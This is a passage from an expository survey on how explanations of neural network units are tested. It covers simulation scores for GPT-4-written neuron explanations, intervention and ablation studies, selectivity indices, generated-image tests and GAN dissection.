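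People gave DINOv2 the highest confidence ratings of the six models, although its features were the hardest to locate and people agreed least about what those features were. A researcher who names a unit after looking at its exemplars has only this kind of confidence to support the name, unless someone tests it on new images.

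## Predicting a unit's activations from a written explanation

Someone who has never seen a unit's exemplars can test an explanation of the unit by using it to predict the unit's activations on new inputs. Doing this for every neuron in a language model would take far too many people. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-4 write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI model.

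### The simulation score

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data, each 64 tokens long, through the model and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Take the five excerpts with the highest activations. Replace negative activations with zero and rescale the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
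3. Show these excerpts and numbers to GPT-4, which writes a short explanation.
4. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and some new excerpts, and have it predict a number from 0 to 10 for each token.
5. Calculate Pearson's correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the simulation score.

Suppose the explanation is "the word 'stop'" and the new text is "We can't stop laughing now". In this invented example, each word is one token:

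| | We | can't | stop | laughing | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Real minus its mean (2) | −2 | 0 | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| Predicted minus its mean (2) | −2 | −2 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Product of the last two rows | 4 | 0 | 48 | 4 | 4 |

The products add up to 60. The squared real differences add up to 48 and the squared predicted differences add up to 80, so the score is 60 / √(48 × 80) = 0.97.

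Bills and colleagues checked this score against a more expensive one. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how much its output changed. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula, which in words is:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron fixed at its mean)

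The result is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than a constant. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation instead, because it was a reasonable substitute. They also worried that GPT-4 might write explanations that only GPT-4 could decode. People preferred higher-scoring explanations, which makes this less likely.

### Why broad explanations score well

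Now suppose the neuron responds to "stop" only after words like "can't" and "don't". Leo Gao, one of the researchers on the project, found a real "don't stop" neuron. On the text "The bus stop was closed", the neuron stays at 0 throughout, but the explanation leads GPT-4 to predict 10 for "stop". Over the ten tokens of both texts, the correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.62. So an explanation that is too broad lowers the score, but only if the test includes a text like the second one.

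The test excerpts usually don't include "stop" without a negation. Bills and colleagues tested explanations either on five random excerpts or on five random excerpts plus five that strongly activate the neuron (top-and-random sampling). Atkinson and Feucht explain that random excerpts alone were awkward because most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain little or no activity to predict. Adding top excerpts fixes that, but in this example every top excerpt contains "can't stop" or "don't stop", and the random ones, 320 tokens in all, will seldom contain "stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" therefore gets practically the same score as "the word 'stop' after a negation".

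In the terms used for labelled data, the score depends heavily on recall and very little on precision. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how little. Take a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". If a share *p* of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

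1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the test has about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. If it doesn't, the explanation can score a perfect 1 even though half of what it predicts is wrong. In the sanity tests, too, correlation on a top-and-random sample usually detected missing labels but often failed to detect extra ones.

A further problem arises when a unit stays active throughout a passage. *Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, a forum post about a related study, reports that GPT-4's explanations for one such direction could distinguish strongly activating fragments from random ones but could not account for the variation within them. That distinction is enough for a decent top-and-random score.

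### How GPT-2's neurons scored

Even with this generous sampling, most scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average of 0.15, so a typical explanation accounted for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Scores were lower in deeper layers. OpenAI's summary of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues report about 1,700. Both counts are well under 1% of the neurons, and OpenAI adds that most of these high-scoring neurons weren't very interesting.

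A neuron may score low because it has no simple function, because GPT-4 missed one that exists, or because GPT-4 made bad predictions from a good explanation. Human explanations scored better than GPT-4's but still scored poorly, so the quality of GPT-4's explanations can't be the only cause of low scores.

Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to raise the score, and repeated this. In layer 10, the average score rose to 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. This shows that the layer contains directions GPT-4 can describe well, but not that GPT-2 XL makes any special use of them, because the search looked only for a high score.

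Lee and colleagues repeated the test on 480 random neurons, using a weaker model, GPT-3.5, to make the predictions, and got an average score of 0.12. Showing GPT-4 the excerpts in simpler ways made almost no difference to the scores. Five of the researchers then rated explanations of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the original project, without knowing which method had produced each explanation. They gave GPT-4's explanations about 4.4 out of 5. On a sample chosen in the same way, the average simulation score was only 0.23. Evidently, people can rate an explanation highly when they see it beside the neuron's activations, even if it is a poor basis for predicting them.

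*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports similarly low scores for a model that processes both images and text: 0.16 for neurons that respond to images, 0.24 for those that respond to text, and 0.235 for those that respond to both. Explanations written from the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly scored higher than those written from random inputs. But the test inputs also came from each neuron's top 20, which favours explanations that describe only strongly activating inputs.

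### All and only the right strings

Huang and colleagues took a random 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8 to see how good the best ones were. In their "observational mode", they read each explanation as the strict input claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string the explanation picks out and on no others.

They tested the two halves of this claim separately. To find strings that an explanation wrongly included, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and write a sentence containing each. To find strings that the explanation wrongly left out, they searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each passage fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

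Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so on average about 36% of the strings that fit an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the strings that activated it did not fit. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. The explanations contain information about the neurons, but these were supposed to be the best 0.6%.

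Counting any activation above zero is a strict test of recall, because a faint response to an unrelated word counts as much as a strong one. Some of the shortfall in recall may come from activations that hardly matter. The threshold doesn't explain low precision, though, because a string that fit the explanation counted as a success even if it activated the neuron only weakly.

One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and responded to days only when they followed "on". Its response seems to depend on the preposition as much as the day. Another neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but it responded about equally to words like "major" and "enormous". Most often, however, when an explanation was wrong, the neuron responded to something coherent but unrelated to the explanation, as a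 polysemantic unit would.

Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the activations of the 16 neurons whose explanations were most similar to the one under test, and F1 rose to 0.73. But 16 random neurons from the same layer gave 0.69, so most of the improvement came from using more neurons rather than from choosing them by their explanations.

### Swapping a neuron's activation

The intervention mode tests whether the model uses the neuron for the concept in its explanation. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL continues with 2024. Suppose a neuron's explanation is "years". The researcher copies the neuron's activation from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, it should now answer 2001.

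Huang and colleagues built two such tasks for each of six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover 27% of all the explanations. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the model's answer in the predicted way. They then swapped larger and larger groups, from 1% of the neurons under study up to all of them, and chose the groups in three ways:

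- **By explanation:** neurons whose explanations named the concept, with the highest scores first.
- **By activation:** neurons that were active on the concept in the test inputs and inactive on other tokens.
- **At random.**

Groups of neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random groups, except for numbers, where they did better than random but still far worse than groups chosen by activation. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by activation accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Choosing by activation had an advantage because it used the test inputs themselves. The comparison with random groups is fair, and it is stronger evidence against the explanations.

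These results count against using the explanations to find which neurons to edit in order to change how a model handles a concept. On these tasks, someone who relied on the explanations would mostly have done no better than by picking neurons at random. The results don't show that the explanations are wrong about what activates the neurons, and OpenAI had acknowledged that its method covers only what a neuron responds to. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or might help it count sentences. Swapping one neuron would also be expected to leave the answer unchanged if many neurons carry the same information.

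### Are words and neurons the right medium?

Huang and colleagues end with two doubts about explaining units in words. The first is that the wording can be vague. One explanation reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it's unclear whether this predicts a response to question marks. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and "pizza and related food items" could include pasta, mozzarella, or both. People can resolve such ambiguities by asking each other what they mean, but GPT-4's explanations came with no way to ask.

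Researchers could write explanations in a less ambiguous kind of English, but readers would then need training to understand them. Huang and colleagues think a programming language might be better. Zhang and Wang describe a similar method, later developed by Gao and colleagues, that describes a unit by short word patterns containing wildcards. A computer can check such a pattern exactly, so precision and recall are easy to measure, but a word pattern can't express an idea like "sarcasm".

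Their second doubt is whether neurons are the right units to explain. If a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, even a perfectly worded explanation of one neuron will reveal little about what the model does. This problem is hard to distinguish from the first in their data, because a vague explanation and a badly chosen unit both produce low scores.

### One neuron, several datasets

A test can also go wrong because of the texts it uses. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things like documents and business cards out of bags and pockets. Each set of texts suggests a clear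 explanation that is wrong for the other two.

The researchers then repeated this with randomly chosen neurons and four datasets totaling about 625,000 sentences. Two people read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top sets but only 14% of the random sets, so they weren't just imagining patterns. However, the patterns changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

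Random directions did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets. Bau and colleagues found the opposite in AlexNet, where rotating a layer destroyed most of its detectors. The two tests differ, since finding some pattern in ten sentences is much easier than matching a label across a whole dataset. Still, the random-direction result means that a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron is a special direction.

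Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by two facts about BERT:

- The model places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours, and neighbours have something in common.
- Each dataset occupies its own region. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which dataset a sentence came from.

They also looked for broader patterns by checking whether a given word becomes steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rises. This held for 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7% in both.

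They advise testing a hypothesis on several datasets. In 62% of the comparisons between two datasets, all ten top sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more than any of the top ten from the other. If the two datasets had been merged, the top ten sentences would have shown only one of the patterns. It is therefore better to look at each dataset separately, and to score an explanation on a dataset that was not used to write it.

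An explanation that is true only of a neuron's strongest activations should include that limit, even if those activations show what the neuron is for and the weaker patterns are side effects. The explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons should also include their limits, because GPT-4 wrote and tested them using samples of GPT-2 XL's training data. OpenAI warns that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unusual texts.

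### Cheaper scores: detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token is slow. Sparse autoencoders made this a serious obstacle, because a single one can have millions of features. Zhang and Wang describe two easier tasks that Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, introduced in 2024.

In **detection**, a language model uses an explanation to predict which passages in a set activate the unit. The activating passages come from across the unit's range of activation strengths, not just the strongest, and the others are random.

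In **fuzzing**, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the language model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the unit. Zhang and Wang describe a version that divides the unit's activating passages into ten groups by activation strength and takes seven from each, five with the right tokens marked and two with the wrong ones. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of units, describes a version that also marks random tokens in passages that don't activate the unit.

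Fuzzing can catch mistakes that detection misses. Suppose a unit responds to the word "bus" and its explanation is "public transport". Passages with the word "bus" are mostly about public transport, so the explanation scores well on detection. But the language model can't use it to work out whether "bus" or "ticket" is the active token, so the explanation should score worse on fuzzing.

Simulation took 74 seconds for five examples, while the new tasks took about 4 seconds. Zhang and Wang estimate the cost for 1.5 million features at roughly $1,300, compared with $200,000 for earlier methods. The new scores correlate at 0.61 with simulation scores, so the methods measure related things but would often rank two explanations differently.

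The tasks that need less compute share simulation's main weakness. EleutherAI says they are also biased toward recall, because random passages are a weak test of precision. A random passage is unlikely to contain "bus stop", which would show that the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad. This problem gets worse as features become more specific.

Zhang and Wang also object that an explanation of unlimited length can list five unrelated things, so a unit that responds to all five can score as highly as one with a single meaning. That is fine if the aim is to predict the unit's activations, but researchers often cite such scores as evidence that SAE features have single meanings, which the scores don't measure. Zhang and Wang therefore limit the length of explanations. They also replace the yes-or-no question with a ranking, in which a language model orders a weakly, a moderately and a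 strongly activating passage. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six, however rarely the unit is active.

### Explanations built from outputs

An explanation can also be based on how a unit affects the model's output, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed in 2025. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. A researcher can find the tokens whose logits a unit raises most and describe what they have in common. For OpenAI's example of a neuron that activates on full stops, these tokens might be "The", "It" and "However", and the explanation would be "makes a capitalized word more likely".

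The simulation score is the wrong test for an explanation of how a unit affects the model's output, because it measures only how well the explanation predicts the unit's activations. Suppose a neuron is active on full stops and makes the model more likely to output a capitalized word next. Given the explanation "promotes capitalized words", GPT-4 might predict that the neuron is active on the capitalized words themselves, and the correct explanation would get a low score. Testing this causal claim requires changing the unit's activation and measuring the output, as *FADE* does.

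The two kinds of explanation can also be combined. In May 2025, Neuronpedia changed one of its versions of OpenAI's method so that the explainer sees the tokens a unit promotes as well as the texts that activate it. Neuronpedia also instructed the explainer to leave out wording like "phrases related to", which Huang and colleagues had criticized.

### Testing explanations on generated inputs

Random texts and photographs rarely contain an example that would refute an explanation. Huang and colleagues' observational mode avoids this problem by having a language model write sentences that fit the explanation. Other researchers have based a separate score on the same idea.

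Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method for text. A language model summarizes the short phrases that most activate a unit, then writes new texts to fit the summary. The explanation's score is how much higher the unit's average activation is on these texts than on unrelated ones, in standard deviations. On artificial units with a known function, SASC found the right explanation 88% of the time, and about 67% of the time when the researchers added noise or restricted the texts. They suspect these figures are somewhat inflated, because the phrases came from the same dataset that defined the units.

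For images, *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) gives the explanation to an image generator and compares the unit's activations on the generated images with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. It scores this comparison with inverse AUC and with the mean activation difference divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the control photographs.

This works only if networks respond to generated images much as they do to photographs. Kopf and colleagues compared the two for 50 classes in each of four image classifiers, and the generated images activated the matching output neurons only slightly more than real photographs did. They then scored correct and random explanations for output neurons. In the classifier ResNet18, correct explanations had an average inverse AUC of 0.98 and a mean difference of 6.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 and −0.1 for random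 ones. The score can therefore distinguish a correct explanation from an arbitrary one, though that is much easier than distinguishing "wheel" from "car wheel". When Kopf and colleagues applied the score to existing methods for explaining neurons, explanations of neurons in lower layers were generally less accurate than those of neurons in higher layers.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use generated images to throw out bad explanations as well as to score them. Their method works on the layer just before the output:

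1. **Select** neurons that respond much more strongly to a few images than to a typical one, and take the 20 images that most activate each.
2. **Hypothesize** by cutting out the parts of those images that activate the neuron, sorting them into groups that look alike, and having a model that matches images with text choose two concepts for each group.
3. **Verify** by generating images of each concept and calculating the activation rate, which is the share of these images that activate the neuron more than 99% of ordinary images do.

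For one neuron in ResNet-18, the method produced two concepts, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", both from images that strongly activated the neuron. The activation rate was 26% for the first concept and 98% for the second, so the first was probably wrong.

In another classifier, ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best rival method. But Ji and colleagues discard every concept whose rate is below the average, then recalculate the average from the rest. If four concepts have rates of 95%, 85%, 60% and 20%, the average is 65%, and dropping the last two raises it to 90% without improving any explanation. Without this verification step, their method scored 73%, still well above 58%, but that score also benefits from leaving out neurons that have no clear preference. A fair comparison would also drop the rival methods' worst cases.

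Discarding bad explanations is useful to someone who wants only reliable ones, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the method explains neurons better in general. Ji and colleagues also call their test an intervention, but they change the input, not the neuron. The activation rate therefore supports only a claim about which inputs activate the neuron.

A generated image can also contain things that aren't in the explanation. An image generator prompted for a wheel may well draw a whole car, and a unit that responds to cars would then be mistaken for a wheel detector. Prompting for wheels in unusual places, such as leaning against a tree, addresses this problem.

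A more basic limitation is that a generator produces only what the explanation mentions. If a neuron responds to dogs and to shaggy rugs but its explanation is "dogs", the generator will produce dogs, the neuron will respond to nearly all of them, and no rugs will be tested. Generated inputs can therefore refute the claim that a unit responds to X, but not the claim that it responds *only* to X. EleutherAI notes that a version of this problem can occur even when the explanation covers everything the unit responds to. A model asked for texts to test the explanation "stop" might write many with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop". To find what an explanation leaves out, researchers have to examine all the real inputs that activate the unit.

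### The same test on monkey neurons

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied this loop to neurons in areas V1 and V4 of the macaque visual cortex. V1 is the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, and V4 is a later one. For each of 643 neurons, a language model read descriptions of the 15 images that most activated the neuron and wrote an explanation, and an image generator made new images from that explanation. The V1 explanations mostly described simple patterns such as edges at particular angles, much like what Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats. The V4 explanations combined shape, colour and texture. One V4 neuron, for example, seemed to prefer glossy, eye-like shapes.

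In both areas, 96% of the neurons responded more strongly to a generated image than to 95% of natural images. For random images, only 8% to 9% did. This test is more lenient than an activation rate, because a neuron passed if even one image did, and a computer had first searched for the best position, size and angle. But the computer ran the same search for the random images, so the search can't explain the difference.

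The method also worked for images that suppress a neuron, but much better in V4 than in V1. Generated images pushed 98% of the tested V4 neurons below the 5th percentile of their responses to natural images, but only 57% of the tested V1 neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that what suppresses a V1 neuron may be too fine-grained to put into words. They predicted the responses with computer models trained on recordings from each neuron, rather than showing the generated images to monkeys, so the results also depend on how well those models handle artificial images.

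## Removing or changing units and measuring the effect

To test a causal claim, a researcher changes a unit's activation while the network is running and measures the effect on the output. Ablation, which usually fixes the activation at zero or at its average, tests whether the unit is necessary. Swapping in the activation from another input can test necessity or sufficiency, depending on which input supplies the activation. The researcher can also force the unit to a high value on an input where it is normally inactive. If the predicted effect appears, the unit's activity is sufficient to produce it, at least on that input.

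The constant used for ablation matters. If a unit's activation is always between 4 and 6, fixing it at zero gives later layers a value they have never received, which could itself cause damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, nevertheless found that fixing units at zero did less damage than fixing them at their average activations in networks that classify small photographs. They used zero from then on, and so did most of the studies below.

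Ablation also needs a fair comparison. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that removing five selective components from the language model OLMo 1B lowered its accuracy at giving the next item in a sequence by 80.5 percentage points, but removing random components from the same layer also lowered it by 40.7 points. All five selective components were in the first layer, where almost any damage is serious. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports a better comparison, which involved zeroing 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons in a small language model, chosen because they matched neurons in another model. This did much more harm than zeroing equally many other neurons from the same layers.

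### Are selective units more important?

If single units are the parts that matter in a network, one might expect the most selective ones to matter most. Morcos and colleagues tested this with the class selectivity index:

selectivity = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

Here *μ*₁ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and *μ*₂ is its mean activation on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on photographs of buses and 1 on everything else has an index of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit is equally active on every class, and 1 if it is active on only one. This index gave one AlexNet unit a score of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws.

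They calculated the selectivity index for units in three kinds of image classifier, ablated the units one at a time, and measured how much the network's error on new images rose. In networks that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the error less. In a network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others.

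Morcos and colleagues also found that networks which had memorized randomly labelled images suffered more from ablation than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled data, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. They concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that methods based on studying such units or synthesizing their ideal inputs may mislead. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dipani and Ratan Murty as further evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to importance. (Ratan Murty is also one of Hu's co-authors.)

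#### Measuring the damage to each class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They studied classifiers trained on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

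Such losses barely change overall accuracy because it is averaged over so many classes. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, losing all accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier result that removing more selective units did less overall damage. But removing them did more damage to each unit's worst-hit class. Both findings can be true of the same network, because a selective unit may matter a great deal to a few classes and not at all to the rest.

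Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will do badly by chance. Still, the classes that suffered most made sense. In one case, the damage was greatest for waterfalls, followed by fountains and hot springs. Removing a unit that responded to wheels mostly hurt classes where wheels are an important part. But Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that the class that suffered was not always the one for which the unit was selective.

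Studies of language models have found similarly specific damage. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 46 tasks and six models. For each task, it selected the 0.1% of neurons that seemed most important, replaced their activations with values from other inputs, and measured accuracy on all the other tasks. The damage fell mainly on tasks from the same domain. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that switching off 28 neurons lowered performance on a common-sense test by 17.8%. These were the neurons whose estimated impact differed most between the test's questions and random text. Switching off 28 random neurons, or the 28 with the highest average impact, made almost no difference.

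#### Removing many units, one layer at a time

Averaging over classes explains the ImageNet result well, but not the other two. CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits have only ten classes each, so losing one class could cost up to ten points of overall accuracy. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, suggest another explanation: comparing units from different layers can reverse the relationship. Take four neurons with these invented values:

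| Neuron | Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 5 points |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 6 points |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 1 point |
| D | 2 | 0.7 | 2 points |

In an example with two layers of two neurons each, the more selective neuron in each layer can matter more than the other, even though the more selective neurons seem to matter less when all four are compared together. This is Simpson's paradox. It can arise in real networks because early neurons detect general patterns that everything later depends on, while later neurons are more selective but often duplicate each other.

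Amjad and colleagues also thought that removing one neuron at a time was too weak a test, since other neurons may carry the same information. They trained dozens of small networks on each of three sets of images, then removed more and more neurons in ranked order. They ranked the neurons by their own measure of selectivity and by the mutual information between a neuron's activation and the class. When they ranked the neurons of a whole network together, removing those with the *least* mutual information did more harm than removing neurons at random. When they ranked each layer separately, the neurons with high values were generally the important ones.

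This explanation doesn't settle the matter either. Morcos and colleagues had already examined the layers of their larger networks separately, and found a negative relationship between selectivity and importance in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks and none in later layers. Those networks used batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it. So selectivity predicts importance in some networks, within a layer or for particular classes, but not in general.

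### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation only removes units from networks that have already learned to use them. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed the training to test whether a network needs to develop selective units at all.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Leavitt and Morcos added a term for selectivity:

loss = classification loss − *α* × average selectivity

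They averaged selectivity within each layer first and then across layers, so that layers with many units didn't dominate. If *α* is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces selectivity. At *α* = −1, for example, a network with an average selectivity of 0.35 has 0.35 added to its loss. A positive *α* rewards selectivity. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective for classes, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

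| Network | Images | Normal selectivity | Accuracy as selectivity falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | Rises from 51.6% to 53.6% at a selectivity of 0.22, returns to about the normal level at 0.12, and gets worse below 0.10 |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | No significant loss until about 0.07; about 2 points lower near zero |
| Similar to VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | Higher than ResNet20's | 0.5 points lower at a fifth of the normal selectivity, about 1 point lower at a tenth |

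A unit with a class selectivity index of 0.35 is about twice as active on the class that activates it most as on the others, while a unit with an index of 0.12 is only about 1.3 times as active. ResNet18 could therefore lose most of its class selectivity and still classify images as well as before.

When selectivity was raised, ResNet18's accuracy fell significantly even at the weakest setting tested, and to about 25% at *α* = 5. Pushing selectivity down with the same force did much less harm, which suggests that the damage didn't come merely from adding a strong extra goal to training. At a strength of 2, the networks pushed towards low selectivity were about 6 points more accurate than those pushed towards high selectivity. The researchers also ruled out the possibility that the units had simply become silent on most images.

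The penalty applies only to single units, so a network could avoid it by carrying class-selective signals in mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the mixture with the highest selectivity. On average, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not just moved their selectivity into mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. The networks could work with much less selective units, but they may still have needed class-selective mixtures near the output.

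The result can also be overstated because the index measures selectivity for classes, and a unit can be selective for a feature that several classes share. Suppose that curves appear equally often in all ten classes of images. A perfect curve detector would be equally active on every class, so its index would be 0 and the penalty would not affect it. Or suppose that unit 142, the invented wheel unit, has a mean activation of 5 on each of four vehicle classes and 0 on each of six animal classes. Its highest class mean is 5 and its mean on the other nine classes is 15/9 = 1.67, so its index is only (5 − 1.67) / (5 + 1.67) = 0.5, even though it responds to nothing but wheels.

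Morcos and colleagues had warned that their results might not apply to feature selectivity, and there is some evidence that they don't. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units highly selective for the orientation of edges harmed accuracy more than removing less selective ones. Edges at a given angle can appear in images of any class, so these units were selective for a feature rather than a class.

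The experiment also doesn't contradict the finding about beds. AlexNet may depend on its bed unit even if a differently trained network could recognize youth hostels without one. Understanding how a particular network works requires the ablation result, while judging whether selective units are a good way to build networks requires the training result.

### Units that recognize scenes or draw objects

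Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, make the most detailed case that named units matter. They removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a classifier trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each scene, they ranked the units by how much each one's removal hurt recognition of that scene. They ranked the units using training images and measured the effects on new ones, so units that ranked highly by luck could not inflate the results.

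The four units that mattered most for ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. In the table, the middle column shows the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. The last column shows its accuracy when choosing among all 365 scenes.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
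| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The last two rows show that the 20 units, as a group, were necessary and nearly sufficient for recognizing ski resorts. Removing the units almost eliminated the network's ability to recognize them, and keeping only those 20 preserved most of it. The pattern held for the other scenes. On average, removing the top 20 units reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

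These figures are strong evidence that the network relies mostly on a small group of units to recognize each scene, but weaker evidence that the units' labels are accurate. The researchers chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, and then found that their labels made sense. A label needed an IoU of only 0.04, so a unit labeled "snow" might respond to anything white and smooth.

Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best matched a concept tended to be important for *many* scenes. This makes sense because a tree detector is useful for recognizing forests, parks and gardens, so class selectivity is a poor way to look for one.

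#### Adding doors and removing trees

Networks that create images allow a better test of the names. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator, learns to turn lists of random numbers into pictures that resemble the training photographs. A unit in the generator may help draw a tree, but it can't detect one in the picture, because the picture doesn't exist yet.

*GAN Dissection* (2018) introduced a two-stage method for finding units that cause an object to appear in generated pictures. The first stage looks for units whose activity lines up with the object in the finished pictures. The second stage forces those units off and on to measure their causal effect, which *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes as the difference in how much of the object appears in the two versions, averaged over positions and pictures. The same method can find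 units that cause visible flaws, and removing those units improves the pictures.

Bau and colleagues applied the method to a generator trained on photographs of churches. They removed the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed as they were, and the generator filled in plausible walls and windows where trees had hidden part of a wall.

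They then forced 20 door units to high values at chosen positions. Doors appeared on buildings, most easily where there had been a window, and their size and style suited each building. Doors almost never appeared in the sky or on a tree. The door units are therefore sufficient to produce a door only where the rest of the picture allows one.

Here the researchers chose the units by label, before measuring any effect, and the labels correctly predicted what would change. This supports the names much better than the ski resort result does, but only as names for groups of units. Removing the 20 best tree units left nearly half of the tree area, so other units must also draw trees. Likewise, in a kitchen generator, a unit that matched windows was often inactive in pictures with large windows.

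### Why removing a unit may change nothing

A network can use a feature without depending on any one unit that carries it. The simplest reason is redundancy, in which several units carry the same information. Amjad and colleagues found this in the last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks. They had to remove about 250 of the layer's most informative neurons before a network could no longer classify images, even though 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy. Removing the neurons one at a time would have made each of them seem unimportant.

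A second reason is self-repair, in which later parts of the network partly compensate for an ablation. Hu and colleagues report that Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied attention heads in language models and found that the amount of self-repair varied from one input to another.

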